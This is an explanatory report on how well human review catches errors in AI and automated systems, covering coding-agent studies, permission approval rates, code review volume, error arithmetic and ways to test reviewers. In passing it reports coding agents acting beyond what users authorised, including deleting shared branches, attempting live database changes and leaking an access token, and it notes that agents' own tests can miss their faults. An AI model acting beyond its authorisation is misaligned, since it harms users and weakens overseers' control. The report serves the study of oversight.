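*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find mistakes that cause no visible failure. Each of 36 participants, most with intermediate programming skills, completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The researchers had the agent write correct code in two tasks and code that failed the supplied tests in two. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied tests but broke a requirement. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

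Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not simply accepted the code. The table shows how far their checking went.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
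| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test.

The largest loss came at the second stage, because many checks were too general. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, or running a sensible test with a cancelled charge, might not reveal the error. A test with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero and the code would leave $50. Participants had to think about what this particular program could get wrong to choose that test.

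Some participants asked the agent to check its own code. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the misunderstanding in its tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined faulty engineering programs that agents had written and tested. In 73% of them, the agent's tests left out relevant cases, and in 29% the tests shared an unchecked assumption or error with the program. This analysis covered only faulty programs, so the percentages don't show how often agents' tests work.

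Feedback seems to have helped. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but were better at choosing where to do them. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure may have a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that one success is enough to make people less careful.

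The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that more serious work would have received more checking.

### Permission requests and the 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which concludes that many users approve by reflex.

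Users may be missing dangerous requests, but the approval rate alone can't show this, as with the police officers who used VioGén. Suppose users refuse 30 of 1,000 requests, and 10 of the 1,000 are dangerous. They might have refused all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones, or refused 30 harmless ones and approved all 10 dangerous ones. The approval rate is 97% in both cases. That rate would prove that users miss dangerous requests only if more than 3% of requests were dangerous.

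Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because the researchers knew which requests were dangerous. In each session, they replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Human review would have added little to the automatic check, because testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through.

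Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could plausibly explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers on real projects may be more careful.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans, so most actions no longer need a person's approval. It published the results to justify that change, and fewer interruptions also make the product more attractive. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

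It also reports that, among real sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they can differ even if the two methods are equally safe. For example, if each method produced 6 harmful sessions in 10,000, but the safety system flagged 100 sessions with manual approval and 250 with the automatic check, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%. Users also chose which method to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

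### Why people approve bad requests

Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains.

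Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Their decisions about an agent's actions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether the action fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The researchers recommend that permission systems show more clearly whether an action can be undone. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

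Reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, which cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11.

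The share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules. Most of the rules required the agent to ask, which only postponed the decision. Participants in this group approved, when asked, 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. This group did worse despite receiving fewer requests, so fatigue from too many requests can't easily explain the difference, though the two designs differed in other ways too.

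### Code review when the volume doubles

Companies can also review the finished change, but agents produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

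The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase. The researchers compared developers' output before and after the developers adopted the tools, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times.

The company's total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

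| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that they had no more attention to give, although a silent approval may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Late in the study, the company also began to let software approve some changes without a human reviewer.

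*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviews had also become shallower in projects run by 224 organisations. People continued to review about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. He and colleagues' company may therefore be unusual in that the share of changes reviewed fell, but reviews have become shallower elsewhere too, even for code that people wrote themselves.

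### What the reversal rate can show

Developers can revert (undo) a change after it is merged. If weaker review had let through many changes that broke the program, reverts should have become more common. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

However, the number of reversals can grow even as their share of pull requests falls. The researchers estimate that reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. If a developer went from 100 pull requests with 2 reversals to 180 with 2.8, the reversal rate would fall from 2% to 1.6%, but the company would have 40% more reversals to deal with.

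Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times per developer, faster than pull requests overall. Some may have fixed old bugs that nobody had had time for, and the data can't separate these from bugs in new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, but this rough test misses later fixes and fixes by colleagues.

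The reversal rate excludes faults that nobody has noticed. A security hole may stay hidden for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause an identifiable failure. The stable rate also doesn't show that human review was unnecessary, because automated review expanded at the same time and may have caught some of the same mistakes.

### Tests, reversal and feedback in other fields

Mistakes are easier to find and undo in software than in hiring or benefits decisions. Developers can run the same automatic tests after every change, learn about many faults within minutes, and restore an earlier version of the code. An employer can't test whether a rejected applicant would have done the job better, and a recruiter or caseworker may never find out that a decision was wrong. If a benefit is wrongly stopped, repaying it later doesn't restore a home the person has lost.

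These advantages also let developers concentrate their checks on actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's automatic mode allows edits to a project's own files without a separate check, because developers can review and undo them later, but it checks commands that could do lasting damage. In incidents at the company, agents have deleted branches of shared code, attempted to change a live database and uploaded an access token, a leak that restoring old code would not reverse.

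The company that doubled its output without more frequent reversals is therefore a poor model for a benefits office that wants to double its decisions per caseworker. The failures seem more likely to occur in other fields too, since any reviewer can run a generic check that misses the fault or approve a request without seeing its effect. The size of the problem may differ, though, because developers who expect to be able to undo a mistake may check less carefully than caseworkers who cannot.

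Other organisations could copy some of these advantages. Before launching MiDAS, Michigan could have tested it on an invented claimant who worked for the first half of a quarter and honestly claimed benefits for the second. If MiDAS had flagged the claim as fraud, the test would have exposed the problem with averaging wages before it affected anyone. Somebody would have had to think of that test, as with the refund in the billing task. Agencies can also make decisions easier to reverse by delaying their consequences, as Michigan did when it agreed to suspend collection during appeals.

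## Which measures catch which failures

Reviewers in the eight cases did best when they had information the system lacked and no reason to approve its mistakes. The table therefore shows what the reader or reviewer could see and who gained from the outcome. Evidence is weakest when it shows only whether anyone carried out the measure, and gets stronger as it covers behaviour, accuracy and harm. Model cards and written reasons have separate rows because they work differently.

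| Case and measure | Kind of failure | What the reader or reviewer could see | Who gained from the outcome | Level of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots: warnings | Fluent but false text, flattery | The answer, often with nothing to check it against | The provider, from continued use | Accuracy, in experiments | Mixed; best where users could easily check |
| New York: published bias audits | Group-level error | Pooled ratios, if the employer posted them | Employers, from hiding a low ratio | Carried out | Few audits found; effect on hiring unknown |
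| AI developers: model cards | Known weaknesses of a system | What the developer chose to report | The developer, from wide use | Behaviour | Some readers noticed more problems |
| Antibiotics: written reasons | Poor single decisions | The patient and clear guidelines | The clinician, who saved effort by cancelling | Accuracy | Fewer needless prescriptions while the prompt lasted |
| Hiring and lending: professional review | Group-level error | One pair of applicants at a time | The reviewer, from picking the better performer | Accuracy, in an experiment | Review did not remove the AI's gender bias |
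| Allegheny: call screeners | Single-case error | The call and the family's records | No known financial gain | Accuracy | Staff made up for many low scores but few high ones |
| Michigan: staff involvement | Mostly rule error | The file and the agency's own rules | The agency, from penalties | Accuracy | The agency later reversed 44% of these findings |
| Medicare: clinician sign-off | Single-case error | The records the doctor sent | The contractor, from refusals | Behaviour | Less treatment; share of wrong refusals unknown |
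| Coding agents: developer review | Single-case error | The code, but often not a command's effect | The developer, from faster work | Accuracy, in experiments | Most planted faults got through |

The results can't show which measures work best, because the errors differed in difficulty and the researchers counted different things. No row in the table reports an effect on harm. The Colorado child-welfare trial measured harm, but it tested a score rather than a safeguard.

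### Matching the measure to the failure

An informed reviewer is well suited to catching errors in single cases, because the evidence of the mistake is in the file or available by phone. Allegheny's screeners had both sources. Reviewers also need to know what to look for. The developers in the experiment on silent defects could see all the code, but their checks missed the fault in about half the cases. Medicare's clinicians may be well qualified to spot a wrong refusal, but they work for companies that earn money from refusals.

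Finding group-level errors requires statistics on many decisions, and fixing them requires someone who can change the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, developers watch results across many patients and retrain the model if necessary. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces laws and contracts. The paper places group fairness monitoring outside the real-time layer because it requires data pooled over days or weeks. The framework came out of an expert seminar and is not evidence that the layers work, but it fits the hiring experiment well.

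The Allegheny fault shows why an organisation may need several measures at once. Staff made up for many wrong scores without discovering the fault, but someone comparing a sample of scores with the underlying records could have found it much sooner.

Rule errors need legal and technical checks before launch. A lawyer can check whether the law permits the rule, and a tester can run invented cases with known answers. Someone also needs the power to stop the system, preferably someone whose budget doesn't benefit from its errors. In Michigan, the lawyer who objected to the fraud rules could only recommend changes. An agency could also decide before launch to stop the system automatically if, say, judges reverse more than a fifth of appealed decisions.

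Readers need a source they can check quickly when a system produces fluent but false text. None of the eight cases tested a safeguard against performance that worsens after launch. The obvious candidate is repeating the same accuracy test on recent data every few months, because a single reviewer sees too few errors to notice a gradual rise.

### What review gains and costs

Reviewers can correct a wrong output, but they can also spoil a right one. After review, the share of decisions that are wrong is:

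e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Here e is the system's error rate, h the catch rate and f the false override rate. The first term covers the wrong outputs reviewers miss, and the second the right outputs they change. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends counting both, along with the errors reviewers correct and the cases they pass on to someone else, which the formula leaves out.

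Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the errors but wrongly change 4% of the correct decisions. They fix 300 of the 500 errors and introduce 380 new ones among the 9,500 correct decisions, so the number of errors rises from 500 to 580.

Review reduces errors only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f. In this example, the false override rate would have to be below about 3.2% (300 divided by 9,500). The limit gets stricter as the system improves. If the system got 1% of decisions wrong and the catch rate stayed the same, the limit would be about 0.6%.

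Reviewing fewer cases can give a better result. Suppose the organisation can rank the decisions by risk, and the riskiest 1,000 contain 300 of the 500 errors.

| | No review | Review of all 10,000 | Review of the riskiest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System errors outside the review | 500 | 0 | 200 |
| System errors that reviewers miss | 0 | 200 | 120 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | 0 | 380 | 28 |
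| Total errors | 500 | 580 | 348 |

If every case takes equally long, this needs a tenth of the reviewing time. The gain depends on choosing the right cases. A random 1,000 cases would contain about 50 errors, and reviewing them would leave 508 errors in total.

Systems differ in how well they identify their own doubtful outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

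The example also assumes that reviewers do as well on risky cases as on easy ones, but they may not, because the same cases can be hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites a classic experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Selective review can still reduce errors even if reviewers do considerably worse on risky cases. If they caught only 30% of the errors in the riskiest 1,000 cases, 438 errors would remain, fewer than with no review.

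The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. If 400 of the 500 errors came from an unlawful rule that reviewers also applied, reviewers would miss those 400. If they caught 60 of the other 100, a false override rate above about 0.6% would make review harmful.

### Ability and caution

A reviewer who misses errors may be unable to recognise them, or may recognise some but hesitate to override. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

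In the standard model, a reviewer feels some suspicion about every output, and more on average about wrong ones. The reviewer overrides an output when suspicion passes a threshold. Some correct outputs arouse more suspicion than some wrong ones, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. A lower threshold catches more errors but also overrides more correct decisions.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For the reviewers in the example, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.75), or 2.0. In the next table, d′ stays at 2.0 and only the threshold changes.

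| Reviewers | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to override | 80% | 12% | About 1,240 |
| As in the example | 60% | 4% | 580 |
| Slow to override | 37% | 1% | About 410 |

Reviewers who are slow to override the system miss most of its errors but leave the fewest errors overall, because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones. This ranking treats all errors as equally harmful. The reviewers in the middle row do best if a missed error does three times as much harm as a needless change, and those quick to override do best if it does eight times as much. Such a difference in harm could justify the Allegheny screeners' readiness to investigate.

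The theory also helps explain why some remedies work less well than expected. A general warning may only make people more willing to reject the system's decisions, whether right or wrong, while giving them the case file or more time can help them tell which decisions are wrong.

People also become less likely to flag errors when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews X-ray screening research in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They also raised fewer false alarms and looked at fewer objects in each image. Reviewers of a very accurate system may become less alert in the same way. Selective review could counteract this, because a larger share of the cases that reach people would contain errors.

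The theory is harder to apply to unfairness because, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out, someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs a reviewer should have caught. For example, a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule but fails a standard that requires equal selection rates.

### Deciding which cases people should see

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a method for dividing cases between people and AI. The AI must be calibrated, so that when it rates statements as 70% likely to be true, about 70% of them are. The organisation shows people these ratings and measures how often they decide correctly at each rating. It then automates the cases where the AI alone would be right more often and gives people the rest.

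If the AI's rating is x, following it gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. People who see the rating are right with probability V(x). At a rating of 0.5, the AI is right half the time, but people in the researchers' experiment were right 62% of the time, so those cases should go to people. The method assumes that V depends only on the rating people see, and not on which other cases the AI decides.

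The researchers tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with ratings from GPT-4o. They could search the web and earned a bonus for correct answers. The AI alone did better than people when its rating was below 0.33 or above 0.69. In September, 2,000 new participants tried several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct |
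|---|---|
| People, without the AI's rating | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's rating | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people without its rating | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people with its rating | 74.9% |

People who decided every case did slightly worse than the AI alone, even when they saw its rating. Giving people only the uncertain cases worked better than either approach. Showing them the AI's rating on those cases added 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right cases for people to decide, rather than from combining human and AI judgment on the same case.

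Participants lost accuracy mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues found little sign that participants undervalued the AI's ratings. In an earlier study by two of the same researchers, radiologists undervalued the AI but were not overconfident. Training that tells reviewers to trust an AI more might therefore help the radiologists but do little for these participants.

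The August 2026 version of the paper uses the earlier participants' behaviour, not a new experiment, to estimate results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access. The model alone gets 86.4% of the statements right. Letting people decide every case would reduce this to 83.0%, and dividing the cases between people and the model would raise it only to 86.7%. Under that division, people would still receive 13.9% of the statements but would improve very little on the AI's answers.

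The method would be harder to use in hiring or child protection, where the right answer is seldom known. It could also go badly wrong if the records used as the right answers contained the system's own mistakes. If Michigan had calibrated its fraud system against its past fraud findings, the system would have looked accurate in cases based on averaged wages, and the method would have automated those cases.

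Some organisations must leave every decision to a person. The experiment suggests they should still show that person the AI's rating, since doing so raised accuracy by 3.4 points. A simpler three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well (72.5% accuracy).

### When people and AI together do better

The fact-checking result fits a broader pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expresses differences in standard deviations.

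People and automated systems together did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. An organisation that compares assisted staff only with unassisted staff will therefore often conclude that the combination works and miss that one of the two alone would have done better.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the difference because they used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks.

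| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Tasks where people chose between set options showed losses, while tasks where they created something, such as text or images, showed a gain of 0.19 that was not significant by itself. Almost all the safeguards in the eight cases involve choosing, so the losses are the relevant result.

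The studies are a limited guide to workplaces. They measured performance at tasks researchers chose, and people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Only three experiments assigned different parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The AI systems also date from 2023 or earlier. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, which should make losses from combining the two more common unless people have information the AI lacks.

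Feedback on whether their decisions were right may help people work better with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment gave people 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included feedback. People and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12 with feedback and fell short by 0.17 without it, but neither figure clearly differed from zero.

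Feedback seemed to matter more when the AI explained its answers. The estimate was a gain of 0.30 with explanations and feedback, though still uncertain, compared with a loss of 0.31 with explanations alone. People may need to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers before the explanations help them. However, no study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

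### Testing a checkpoint

An organisation can check on paper that its reviewers have training, authority and a way to stop the system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that such checklists are cheap but can create a false impression that oversight works. Testing reviewers takes more money and expertise, and the result may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest testing when a checklist leaves doubt.

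Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure the catch rate. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the testers know, and face sanctions if they refuse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends similar tests for companies whose AI agents do research, such as submitting a code change with a hidden back door. It found no published test of this kind on the companies' human reviewers.

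Planted errors can be too easy to recognise. At one European airport, screeners detected 88% of the fictitious threats inserted into X-ray images. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners there to rate 600 of the images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of the images with threats among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with threats in bags. Screeners may therefore have detected some of the threats because the images looked unrealistic.

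A test that uses planted errors may also leave out the kinds that reviewers tend to miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with no omissions would have made the systems look better. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used eight planted defects, three of which people could find only by checking a claim against its evidence.

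Ghanem proposes comparing how often reviewers miss the system's real errors with how often they miss planted ones. If they miss 40% of the real errors and 20% of the planted ones, the planted errors make the checkpoint look better than it is. The comparison requires someone to find the real errors independently.

Time pressure also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial reports that each contained at most one planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the wrong figures when it could look up one item, and all of them when it could look up nine. People may behave differently, but a test that gives staff an hour per case is also unlikely to predict what they catch in five minutes.

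Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Measuring false overrides takes even more cases, and the organisation must know that the automated decision in each one was correct. With 1,000 such cases, a measured rate of 4% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, too wide to show whether the true rate is above the 3.2% limit in the example. With 5,000 cases, the margin is about half a percentage point.

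If reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, the organisation can count how often the answer changed their judgment from wrong to right and from right to wrong. These counts may be misleading if reviewers put little effort into a first answer they expect to revise, or more effort than they would in normal work. Agreement between a reviewer's first judgment and the AI's answer is also weak evidence that they are right if both relied on the same faulty file.

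An override rate is more informative when compared with the system's error rate, which the organisation can estimate by having independent experts decide a random sample of cases. Even then, the two rates can be close when many overrides are mistakes. In the example, 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 6.8%, but 380 of the 680 overrides are mistakes.

Review times showed that human review at Cigna was a formality, but they can also mislead. Participants interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described long exchanges with an AI during which they barely thought about its output. A shorter time may also be reasonable, as in the fact-checking experiment, where showing the AI's rating reduced the time people spent by about 8% with almost no loss in the overall quality of their own information. If managers set a minimum time, staff may leave the file open until it has passed.

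Appeals reveal some errors that reviewers missed, but nobody appeals a decision that is wrongly in their favour. Some appeals succeed only because of new evidence. A low number of appeals may mean that decisions are good or that notices are unclear.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether staff found each defect during review, afterwards or only once the product was in use. A benefits office could do the same for wrong decisions. Finding few errors late would be reassuring only if the office had looked for them, so it would also need to re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody had appealed.
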